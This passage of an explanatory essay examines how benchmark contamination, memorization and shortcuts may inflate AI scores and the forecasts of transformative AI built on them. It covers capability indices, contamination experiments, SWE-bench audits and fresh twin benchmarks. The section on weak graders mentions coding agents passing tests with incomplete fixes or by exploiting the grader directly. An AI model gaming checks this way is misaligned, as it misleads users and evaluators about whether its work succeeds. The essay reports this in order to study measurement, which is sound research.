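# How far memorization and shortcuts should discount AI forecasts based on benchmarks

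## How benchmark trends become forecasts, and the argument for discounting them

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and researchers use benchmarks to compare AI models. Forecasters also plot the scores of successive models and extend the trend to estimate when it will reach a level they consider important. That level usually represents transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, or a narrower milestone on the way there.

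Forecast dates for transformative AI have moved closer in recent years. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, found this shift in expert surveys, prediction markets and forecasting models based on computing power. Critics object that part of the rise in benchmark scores does not reflect greater ability, because a model may have seen the questions in training or found a way to score well without the skill being tested. If they are right, transformative AI may be further off than the trend suggests, depending on how the forecast uses the inflated scores.

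### From scores to a scale

To forecast AI progress from benchmarks, a forecaster scores the models, puts the scores on a scale with room for higher scores, fits a trend over time, and chooses the level that counts as transformative.

A model's benchmark score is the share of items it answers correctly. The score depends on the tester's choices, such as the wording of the prompt, the software built around the model and the computing power it may use on each answer. A model that guesses on four-option questions scores about 25%, and mistakes in the answer key can keep a perfect model below 100%.

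Forecasters can't simply extend a line of percentages, because scores can't exceed 100%. If the best score is 70% and rises 20 points a year, the line reaches 110% in two years. Well before that, the benchmark saturates, meaning the leading models all score at or near the top and their scores no longer tell them apart. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that a bad model and an extremely bad one can also both score 0%, so a benchmark is informative only while models score somewhere in the middle. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, according to Sarma and colleagues, while the forecasts they are meant to support may cover ten.

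Forecasters have two usual remedies. One is to measure task length instead of percentage scores. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model has a given chance of completing, usually 50%. Tasks can always get longer, so this scale has no upper limit. The other is a capability index, which combines many benchmarks of different difficulty into a single scale.

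### The Rosetta Stone scale

The best-documented index comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the research paper behind Epoch AI's summary. They give every model $m$ a capability $C_m$ and every benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ on the same scale, and assume that the two determine the score through an S-shaped curve:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

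The slope $\alpha_b$ reflects how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. When the slope is steep, a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most items to passing most of them. With a slope of 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The score rises to 73% at one unit above that level, 88% at two and 95% at three. Equal gains in capability from there add fewer and fewer percentage points, so a score that flattens near the top does not show that progress has slowed.

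Models tested on more than one benchmark link the benchmarks together. If several models are tested on both an old, easy benchmark and a new, hard one, their scores determine how much harder the new one is. A later model tested only on the new benchmark can then be placed on the same scale as models tested only on the old one. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with three or fewer scores. They used least squares to jointly estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope. The units are arbitrary, so they set WinoGrande, a commonsense test from 2019, to difficulty 0 and slope 1. On this scale, GPT-4 (March 2023) has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

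The fit uses neither release dates nor training compute, so the nearly straight rise in capability over time is a finding. But the spacing of the units depends on the assumed S-curve. When Ho and colleagues replaced that curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, it performed about as well in cross-validation, so the data do not settle which curve is right. Forecasts depend on the distances between models, which are less certain than their order.

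A single number also hides differences between skills. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on a mathematics version of Epoch AI's current index but 164 on a software version, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. The six-point gap between Astra's scores equals about five months of progress at the recent pace. A forecaster who cares about one kind of work could be wrong by that much even if the models had memorized no answers.

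### The trend and its extrapolation

To fit the trend, Ho and colleagues kept only the frontier models, those that set a new record when they came out. The frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. A year of progress is thus about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They refitted the model 100 times with random benchmarks left out and got a median slope of 0.54, so the trend does not hang on a few benchmarks. (That check could not detect inflation that most benchmarks share.)

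Extended in a straight line, the trend reaches about 4.4 units in October 2028. The arithmetic behind any such date is a distance divided by a speed:

$$\text{years to go} = \frac{L - C_0}{r}$$

where $L$ is the chosen level, $C_0$ the current frontier and $r$ the yearly gain. From GPT-5's 2.65, released in August 2025, a level of 4.4 is 1.75 units away, or 3.2 years at 0.55 a year. At the two ends of the confidence interval the same level arrives in early 2028 or in mid-2029. An inflated score can enter this fraction through the frontier, through the speed, or through the level if the forecaster sets it by looking at benchmarks.

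Ho and colleagues call the forecast naive. It doesn't model what drives the trend, so it would miss a slowdown in the growth of computing power or a speed-up from AI that helps with AI research. They also tested the method as of September 2024, just as developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. A line fitted then would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress.

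Since the paper appeared, the pace has held and may have quickened. Epoch AI maintains a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), rescaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The two models are 0.84 units apart on the Rosetta Stone scale, so 0.55 units is roughly 13 index points. In data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the frontier had gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174. The earlier trend gave about 168 for that date, and the new score is at the top of the 90% prediction interval, which runs from about 164 to 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, call the jump notable but "just one data point". Epoch AI had also just revised its scoring method, though this changed scores by only about a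 point on average.

By the same rough conversion, 4.4 units correspond to about 192 index points. At 14 points a year, the trend line reaches that level in the summer of 2028, or early that year if counted from Fable 5.2's score. The October 2028 figure therefore looks slightly late so far as an extrapolation of benchmark scores.

The faster pace may be real in mathematics and code without extending to other work. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared four measures and found that three of them, including the ECI and METR's time horizon, sped up to roughly two or three times their earlier rate around the time reasoning models arrived. All three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and where companies have concentrated their training. The fourth measure came from WeirdML, a benchmark that gives a model five attempts to submit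 working code, without outside tools. It showed no acceleration, but the comparison is weak because only a year of the data predates reasoning models.

### Choosing the level

A score of 4.4 on the Rosetta Stone scale means only that a model would do well on benchmarks much harder than those models could handle in 2025. The scale doesn't mark any score as "transformative", so forecasters have to work out separately how a score relates to events in the world.

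One way is to translate the index into task length. Ho and colleagues fitted capability against the logarithm of METR's time horizon and found a close match ($R^2$ = 0.85). One unit of capability corresponds to a time horizon about forty times longer, so the steady gain of 0.55 units a year corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon, with a doubling every four to five months. The match supports the ranking of models, but it is much weaker evidence that scores aren't inflated, because both measures rest on models' success at test tasks, and whatever raises scores across the board will raise both.

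Another way is to place people on the scale, as the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab did when it extended the framework to include levels of human expertise. A reader objected that its claims could not be literally true, because average people, skilled generalists and domain experts all still have jobs. The objection is fair, because AI can match experts on test questions before it can replace them. Much of the disagreement about timelines concerns the gap between the two.

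A forecast's date can depend more on the choice of milestone than on any dispute about scores. Sarma and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) primarily as systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. They cite a survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines, was 2116. These dates are opinions, but forecasters who extrapolate trends must also choose a milestone. Some groups partly avoid this difficulty by forecasting something nearer and narrower. The AI Futures Project, for instance, extrapolates the time horizon to estimate when a leading AI company will have an "Automated Coder", a coding AI that it would rather keep than its human software engineers.

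### The argument for longer timelines

Memorization means that a model answers from a stored copy, or near-copy, of an item or its solution instead of working the answer out. Contamination, the presence of benchmark items or close equivalents in the training data, makes memorization possible. An item can be in the training data without being memorized, since the model may retain nothing useful from it or may be able to solve it anyway. A shortcut is a way to score on an item without the ability it is meant to test, such as picking the multiple-choice option that is phrased most like a textbook. Inflation is the part of a measured score, or of its rise, that comes from memorization or shortcuts and does not reflect the ability being tested. A discount is the correction a forecaster makes for inflation.

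The argument that forecasters should apply a discount, and so expect transformative AI later, has four premises.

1. Part of the gain in scores comes from retrieved answers, contaminated training data or shortcuts. Researchers can test this directly. They search training data for benchmark items, reword familiar questions, write new ones, and read the steps by which a model reached its answer.
2. That part will not carry over to transformative work. Evidence for this has to come from outside the benchmark, from related tests and above all from trials and records of real work.
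3. It distorts the quantity that forecasters extrapolate. The inflation has to change the slope of the trend or the distance left to the chosen level, and the most useful evidence compares how fast scores rise on public benchmarks and on contamination-resistant ones, whose items are private, newer than the model's training data or freshly generated.
4. Forecasters have not already allowed for it. This is a question about particular timeline models and what their builders assume. The record of past forecasts bears on it as well, because a method that ignored heavy inflation should have predicted more real-world change than arrived.

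If all four hold, the date moves later. The premises do not say by how much.

Even if models memorize answers, how much to discount a forecast depends on what it predicts and whether it already allows for inflated scores. Suppose a company trains a model on thousands of programming problems much like those in a benchmark. The model's score rises by more than its general ability does, so the gain is partly inflated as a measure of general ability. But if the forecast is about the automation of programming, skill at that kind of problem may be a good part of what automation requires. And if a forecaster who distrusts benchmarks has already set a very demanding threshold for that reason, discounting the scores as well would count the same doubt twice.

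Critics of the view that human-level AI will arrive by 2030 argue mainly that benchmark scores are inflated and are a poor guide to performance on real work. They point out that psychologists check whether a test predicts performance on anything else before relying on it, and that this has been done far less for AI benchmarks. They also say that developers have strong incentives to tune for the test, and that models often fail on altered or harder versions of tasks they seemed to have mastered. These are reasons to doubt what a score means, but none is yet an estimate of how far off the trend line is.

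Landgrebe and Smith (2026) go much further in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, arguing that AGI is impossible. Training makes a model's average error small on a sample of past cases, which they argue is informative about future cases only if both come from the same fixed distribution. They hold that human intelligence and its surroundings never supply such a distribution. They also criticize benchmarks by invoking Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. But they concede that compromised benchmarks do not prove their thesis, because a faulty instrument cannot show whether an ability is present or absent. Their mathematical argument, if accepted, rules out every date for AGI and so leaves no use for a discount. Without it, their criticism of benchmarks is a reason to think scores are inflated but reveals little about timing. Others can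 test their prediction that benchmarks built from constantly renewed, unseen material will show that models cannot cope with what was missing from their training.

Those who resist the argument seldom deny that scores can be inflated. Sarma and colleagues write that benchmarks degrade quickly through contamination, saturation and optimization, but they still consider the shift toward earlier dates a meaningful signal because several forecasting methods agree on it. Epoch AI accepts that developers can optimize a model for specific benchmarks without making it better across the board, but still extrapolates its index. Ho and colleagues partly allowed for the problem in advance by leaving out systems heavily optimized for one benchmark, such as the many special-purpose agents built for the coding test SWE-bench Verified. This keeps the most obvious specialists out of the trend but doesn't address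 benchmark material in the training data of the general models that remain.

Others who expect rapid progress agree that models are less useful than their scores suggest, but they explain the gap differently. They argue that models are unreliable over long tasks and lack the unwritten knowledge that people pick up on a job, and that a project can move only as fast as its slowest step. If so, the scores may be accurate but measure the wrong thing. A forecaster who accepts this explanation would raise the level the trend has to reach, or add a delay after it gets there, without changing its slope.

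## How memorization and shortcuts raise scores

A benchmark score can overstate a model's ability for several reasons, and some affect performance more widely than others. A model that has memorized the answer to one question gains only on that question, but a model that has practised on thousands of similar questions may gain across the whole benchmark, and some of what it learned may be useful elsewhere. A forecaster needs to know which of these happened before deciding how much to discount the score.

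### Verbatim copies in the training data

Developers train language models on text from the web. Many benchmarks are posted there, often with their answers, so test items can end up in the training data word for word.

In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) deliberately added test items to training data. They trained small models from scratch, with 34 to 344 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. One copy made the models better at predicting the text of the solutions, but not at producing correct answers. With ten copies or fewer, scores stayed near those of models trained without the test set. At around 100 copies, they jumped to the maximum.

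The researchers then reworded the problems while keeping the numbers, or changed the numbers while keeping the wording. Either change brought the scores back to nearly zero. The models had memorized the text of 5,000 solutions but learned no mathematics they could apply to new problems.

Memorization raised scores less on problems with long solutions, because a model reciting a solution has to reproduce it without a mistake. Randomness in the choice of words also lowered scores. A common setting reduced the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, compared with about 2 for models that had seen few or no copies of the test data.

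It is hard to say how many copies a much larger model would need. For the largest model in the experiment, 100 copies made up about 2% of all training text, and a benchmark is unlikely to reach that share of a frontier model's data by accident. But the same number of copies had a greater effect on larger models, so the share is a poor guide.

Models also forget test questions they saw in training. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues included the same test questions in training up to 144 times. The resulting score advantage could disappear once training ran past five times the compute-optimal amount of data, which is the amount that gives the best model for a fixed computing budget. Many modern models train on more than that. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports replicating this forgetting, except that questions repeated 144 times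 still gave a significant advantage at the end of training.

A model has little chance to forget test items that it sees late in training. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) examined Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data. They found at least 49.5% of the test items from ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic-grid puzzles, in the data for the final stage of training. This stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good grade. The Olmo team's reported ZebraLogic score rose from 18% to 28.4% in a stage whose data contained no copies of test items, then to 32.9% in the final stage. Most of the improvement therefore came in the stage without copies. Spiesberger and colleagues attributed that first rise to better reasoning, and said the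 last 4.5 points probably came from training on the test. The Olmo team has since fixed the error.

### What frontier models remember of SWE-bench Verified

Nobody outside the leading companies can search their training data. The best-documented case of memorization in their models involves SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark of 500 tasks. Each task comes from a bug report or feature request that the maintainers of an open-source Python project have already resolved. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. It succeeds if its code passes hidden tests, some of which the maintainers wrote for the original fix.

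*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) is OpenAI's audit of a benchmark it assembled in 2024. At least six software engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that o3, an older OpenAI model, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. OpenAI found material faults in 82 of them (59.4%), or about one in six of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The share is probably lower among the tasks that o3 solved reliably, since o3 could not have solved a task with impossible tests.

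In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow, meaning they required a detail the description never mentioned. One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, and its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that gives the function any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for features the description didn't mention. For example, one original fix resolved three separate bugs, and the tests cover all three even though the task describes only one.

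Faults like these lower scores, but they also make memorizing a fix unusually helpful, because the fix contains what the description leaves out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django, the web framework, had added such a parameter around version 4.1. If recall of this kind explains all 31 successes, it raised the model's score by 6.2 percentage points.

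OpenAI then checked whether its competitors' models had similar knowledge. It gave GPT-5 each task, along with the reference fix and tests, and 15 turns to get details out of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Another model judged how much each answer revealed, and OpenAI also checked the strongest cases to make sure that GPT-5 had not given the details away itself.

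GPT-5.2 produced the reference fix for one task from a fragment of the task's description. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method that another fix changed and quoted a comment from the code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's ID to reproduce its description and fix, down to the line numbers. These are selected examples with no count of how often such recall occurred, so they show that all three models had seen some of the tasks and solutions, but not how much of their scores came from having seen them.

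OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. The company stopped reporting scores on it and urged other developers to do the same. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. OpenAI at first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor, but after judging about 30% of its tasks broken, the company withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

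Some of the recalled knowledge would be useful at work. A programmer who remembers what Django 4.1 added will write better Django code. But this helps only with software whose history was public when the model was trained, and much commercial code is private.

### Soft contamination

Developers try to keep test items out of their training data, but their filters mostly search for text that shares a long enough string with a test item, so a reworded item gets through. Spiesberger and colleagues call such an item a semantic duplicate. Their definition also covers harder or more general problems, as long as learning to solve them is enough to solve the test item. Training on semantic duplicates is called soft contamination.

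One example comes from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises for beginners. The exercise is to flatten a nested list, which means turning lists within lists into a single list. The Olmo 3 training data contain a function that does the same thing by a different method, with different variable names and comments, so the two share almost no text.

To measure how common this is, the researchers searched all the data from Olmo 3's later training stages and a 1% sample of the much larger data from the earlier stages, about 260 gigabytes in total. They converted every passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that places passages with similar content close together. For each test item, they took the 100 closest passages in each of five datasets and used Gemini 3 Flash to identify semantic duplicates. They found at least one duplicate for 75.9% of the problems from CodeForces, a competitive-programming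 site, and for every problem in MBPP.

The CodeForces figure could be too low, because the search covered only 1% of the early training data and Gemini missed about 30% of the pairs in which the training problem was a more general version of the test problem. It could also be too high, because Gemini accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs that the researchers had labelled as non-duplicates. Each test item was compared with hundreds of passages, so even a small error rate per pair could give many items a false match. The researchers ran a second pass with a stronger model to remove these. If only the closest passage is counted, 28% of CodeForces problems have a duplicate, compared with about 90% for MBPP. Easier CodeForces problems are more likely to have one.

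Standard filters would have caught few of these duplicates. The researchers rebuilt the filters that several developers have described and ran them on the confirmed duplicates. The most effective filter, from the GPT-4 technical report, looks for a shared run of 50 characters. It removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.3% of the MBPP ones. All the filters together removed 10.9% and 0.6%.

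Semantic duplicates could be common without affecting scores. To test for an effect, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half and fine-tuned Olmo 3 (trained it a little further) on duplicates of one half. They then tested it on the original items from both halves and on a control, a second benchmark from a similar field. If the model had only memorized answers, it would improve only on the half whose duplicates it had seen. They call a gain "shallow generalization" when it reaches the unseen half but not the control.

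| Benchmark and training material | Seen half (%) | Unseen half (%) | Control (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR: no fine-tuning | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR: exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR: semantic duplicates | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 | 28.3–29.8 |
| ZebraLogic: no fine-tuning | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| ZebraLogic: exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic: semantic duplicates | 28.0–39.2 | 28.4–36.8 | 49.3–50.7 |
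| MBPP: no fine-tuning | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| MBPP: exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP: semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

The MuSR items are murder mysteries in which the model has to pick the killer from two suspects. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both the half used for training and the unseen half, and training on rewritten stories with the same logic worked as well as training on exact copies. Memorized answers can't explain the gain on the unseen half. The model more likely learned how this kind of mystery works. MuSR's creators generated all the stories from logic trees with the same few branches, such as means, motive and opportunity, so training on one half helps with the other. The model also trained on worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, and may have picked up that model's method.

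Results differed on the other two benchmarks. On ZebraLogic, exact copies raised accuracy by 11.5 points on the seen half and 6.5 on the unseen half, while semantic duplicates had almost no effect. The most heavily rewritten duplicates lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. About half of ZebraLogic was already in Olmo 3's training data, so many of the "unseen" puzzles were not new to the model. On MBPP, exact copies raised accuracy by 16.6 points on the seen half and 2.4 on the unseen half, which is close to plain memorization. Semantic duplicates added 8.7 points on the seen half and 7.2 on the unseen half, and they also raised the control score.

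When the researchers fine-tuned the model on the passages most similar to the test items, excluding duplicates, accuracy barely changed on MuSR and MBPP and fell on ZebraLogic.

The evidence that the gains don't carry over to other benchmarks is weaker, because two of the three controls were poor. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, the control for MuSR, where random guessing gives about 24%. A modest improvement in detective reasoning could easily go undetected on a benchmark that hard. ARC-Challenge, the control for ZebraLogic, consists of science questions, which have little to do with logic grids. HumanEval, the control for MBPP, is a much better match because it is also a set of short Python problems, and the gain did carry over to it.

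In these experiments the fine-tuning data consisted entirely of duplicates, which would not happen by accident. The researchers ran a further experiment with a proportion of duplicates they consider realistic. From the MBPP search, they estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test item. They then replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with MuSR duplicates, four for each of 125 items. After ten passes through this data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half, and 13 to 17 points higher on the seen half, than the same models trained on clean data.

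The result for Olmo 3 is the least certain of the three. After five passes, the contaminated and clean versions did equally well on unseen items, and the later gap arose partly because the clean version got worse. For the two Qwen models, from Alibaba, the contaminated versions already had a clear advantage after five passes.

The dose of duplicates in training data is also uncertain. It would probably be smaller for a benchmark of hard or unusual problems than for MBPP, which consists of beginners' exercises that are very common in online code. The researchers found no natural duplicates of MuSR in the Olmo 3 data they searched. But the dose could be larger in frontier models, because developers now deliberately generate rewritten versions of their training material and frontier companies train on far more text than the Olmo team did.

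Spiesberger and colleagues write that their study suggests benchmark gains are "confounded (and so partially shallow), not that they are illusory". They suspect that rising scores partly reflect rising soft contamination, but they did not track contamination across model generations. As an objection to their own project, they suggest that models that generalize poorly may still be useful if developers can bring every common task into the training data.

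### Training on the test task

A model can learn a type of question without seeing any benchmark item or its equivalent. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) uses "training on the test task" for any practice that draws on knowledge of the evaluation tasks during training. Developers may add question-and-answer examples to the training data or rewrite ordinary documents as questions. More subtly, they may choose the data mixture that gives better benchmark scores. The three researchers do not regard any of this as malpractice, since preparing a model for the tasks people will give it is a normal part of building one.

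Fine-tuning on similar questions can raise scores substantially. Fine-tuning older models on about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks raised their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, by about 9 points. Fine-tuning them on about 600,000 mathematics examples raised their scores on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, by about 22 points.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also found a way to separate this effect from memorization. Newer models did better on MMLU than older ones trained with the same amount of computing power, possibly because they had seen the questions. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models had no such lead. These two are usually scored by checking which answer the model rates as the most probable continuation of the question, without listing the options. When the researchers rewrote both in MMLU's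 format, with all four options listed, the newer models led by about as much as on MMLU. Memorized questions should have helped in either format, so the newer models had probably become better at multiple choice.

This kind of gain applies to every item of the same type, including items on benchmarks created after the model was trained. Keeping questions private or writing new ones doesn't prevent it if the format is familiar. How useful the gain is outside tests depends on whether jobs involve the same task, as many do with arithmetic and few do with choosing between four options.

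### Guessable options and weak graders

Other gains come from flaws in the test itself. In multiple-choice benchmarks, the wrong options often look different from the right one. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to pick the right answer from the options alone and tested it on items it had not trained on. It scored 83% on the second version of TruthfulQA, where random guessing gives 50%. On ten-option tests, where random guessing gives 10%, it scored 41% on MMLU-Pro and 51% on MMMU-Pro, whose questions are about images the model did not see.

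Models can sometimes score well by using a simple cue in the answer options. In the first version of TruthfulQA, picking the odd one out was enough for a high score. MMLU-Pro may also contain a cue, because GPT-4 Turbo was used to add wrong options to a four-option test, and these options may differ in style from the original answers.

How much this adds to a score depends on how many answers the model already knows. If it knows a share $k$ of them and guesses the rest correctly at a rate $g$, its score is

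$$s = k + (1-k)\,g$$

A model that knows 60% of the answers on a ten-option test scores 64% if it guesses the rest at random. It scores 76% if it guesses the rest with 41% accuracy, the rate one model reached on MMLU-Pro after being trained to answer from the options alone. If it knows 90% of the answers, the two scores are 91% and 94%. These gaps probably overstate the effect, because the model that reached 41% scored only 23% without that training. A model that can see the question may not use cues in the options at all.

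Test writers can avoid giving away answers through the wording of the options. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) reports that models gained no advantage from seeing only the options on the four-option questions of LEXam, a benchmark of law exams, because of how those options are written.

Models that answer correctly without seeing the question aren't always exploiting a flaw in the test. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models only the options and studied the written reasoning of three. Some of it was shallow, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number on the list. More often the models eliminated false statements, recalled relevant facts or worked out what the question must have been. On ARC, when a model guessed the question and then answered correctly, its guess matched the real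 question 83% of the time. However, written reasoning is an imperfect record of how a model reached its answer, and the researchers could not rule out that some of the questions had leaked into the training data.

Estimates of how much shortcuts raise scores depend on which items a researcher counts. *BenchMarker* (2026) reports that models are much more accurate on items they can also answer from the options alone, but slightly less accurate on items that its stricter check flags as containing a shortcut than on the rest. Many of the items that models can answer from the options alone, but that the stricter check doesn't flag, may simply be easy, so the first comparison may overstate the inflation.

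When a program grades a solution, a model can pass by getting right only what the program checks. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified to see how often this happens. They had a language model write tests for code that the original tests never ran. The model then wrote plausible but wrong solutions that still passed, and more tests to catch them. The 30 leading coding agents had produced 11,041 solutions that passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 of these, about one in five. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

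In one task, the solution has to pass a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original tests tried only a text password, so 25 solutions passed that would have failed with a numeric one. It is debatable whether they should fail, because the request, as Yu and colleagues summarize it, does not mention numeric passwords, and OpenAI's auditors treated tests for unstated requirements as faults. Yu and colleagues did look for overly specific tests and loosen them, but the 16.6-point drop still depends partly on how strict one thinks a grader should be. Human reviewers for OpenAI named tests that check too little as the main fault in 9.4% of SWE-bench Pro tasks, while a review led by AI agents did so in 4.1%.

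An agent can gain points from a weak grader by submitting an honest but incomplete fix or by exploiting the grader directly. The US standards agency NIST notes that models that can run code have many more unintended ways to pass an evaluation. Points gained in either way don't help a user who needs the software to work.

### Shortcuts and narrow skills

One way to tell a shortcut from a skill is to change something that should not matter and see whether the model still succeeds. Balepur and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro four answer options (a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle) without the question. It chose the engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. This was correct, because the question asked which option would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat. When they replaced the engine with a gas stove, an equally good answer, the model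 chose the glass bottle. Its first success came from a shortcut and should not count in a forecast.

Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP exercises gave Olmo 3 a real but narrow skill in writing short Python functions. The model did better on exercises it had not seen, and its HumanEval score rose from 55% to 67%. Training on exact copies of the same exercises brought no such improvement. The gain counts for something in a forecast about programming but for little in one about general reasoning.

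## Estimating how much a score is inflated

To measure inflation, researchers need to know what a model would have scored if it had never seen the benchmark's questions or learned shortcuts for answering them. They can't observe that score for a finished model, so they usually substitute its score on similar questions that it can't have seen. This method overestimates inflation if the new questions are harder than the public ones and underestimates it if they are easier.

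### A fresh twin of the benchmark

The most direct method is to write a new test that matches the old one as closely as possible, and keep it private. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this for GSM8K with a test called GSM1k. Annotators looked at three GSM8K problems and, without help from a language model, wrote a new one that took a set number of steps to solve. Other annotators solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded it if the answers disagreed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,205 remained after this check, a quality audit and a final selection that matched the size of the answers to GSM8K's.

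The two tests seemed very similar. People asked to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, annotators solved an average of 4.36 problems from GSM1k and 4.07 from GSM8K, so GSM1k may be slightly easier. Two models whose training data predate GSM8K each scored about the same on both tests.

The gap between GSM8K and GSM1k scores varied by model. The worst model scored 8 points lower on GSM1k (an earlier version of the paper gave 13). Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models had a gap at almost every size, while the leading OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models of the time had little or none. Even models with a large gap could do arithmetic. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on GSM1k but still solved more than half of its problems.

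In *Benchmark Inflation*, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) used a stricter standard for the match. They wrote a matching set of new questions, which they call a retro-holdout, for part of TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions. They accepted the new set only after four tests showed no clear difference between it and the original. Models older than TruthfulQA had to score equally well on both sets, and the questions had to be about equally similar in meaning. A classifier trained to distinguish the two sets was right 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People picked out the new question from a group of three 31.3% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Twenty models were then tested on both sets, and some scored up to 16 points higher on the public one. The gap was 13.1 points for GPT-3.5 and 11.1 for GPT-4.

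Both results depend on how closely the new questions match the originals, and a test that finds no difference doesn't prove there is none. For Davinci-002, an older model, the measured difference in difficulty was 3.3 points, give or take 8. Older models are also weak, so they may score the same on two tests that differ in difficulty. Haimes and colleagues compare them to a young pupil who may score the same on a mathematics paper that goes up to the end of high school and on one that also includes university questions. When the team applied its tests to the 50 GSM1k problems then public, a classifier distinguished them from GSM8K problems slightly better than chance. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that memorization and imperfect matching could each explain the GSM1k gap equally well.

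A twin can also match the public test too closely, by reproducing its shortcuts. In TruthfulQA, the option "I have no comment" is almost always correct when it appears, and Haimes and colleagues advise looking for such patterns in the original before writing a twin. A model that has learned to pick that option gains as much on a faithful twin as on the public test, so the gap between the two scores doesn't measure this shortcut's effect. Other tests have shortcuts too. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) trained a simple classifier on six surface features of the answers, including word count. Given one right and one wrong answer from HaluEval QA, a test of made-up answers, it would rank them correctly about 97% of the time. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, it did barely better than guessing.

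A twin best measures the advantage of having seen particular questions, but it does not reveal shallow generalization. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained a model on half of the MuSR murder mysteries, its score rose about as much on the other half, so a twin built from the same templates would have shown almost no gap.

### From a gap to an amount of inflation

Suppose a model scores 90% on the old test and 80% on its twin. An earlier model, trained before the old test existed, scored 60% on it, so the gain to explain is 30 points. The inflation in the new score is

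$$\text{inflation} = S_{\text{old}} - S_{\text{twin}} - d$$

where $d$ is the number of points that a model of this ability loses because the twin is harder. If the two tests are equally hard, $d$ is zero. The new model would have scored 80% on the old test without inflation, and 10 of the 30 points, a third of the gain, are inflated.

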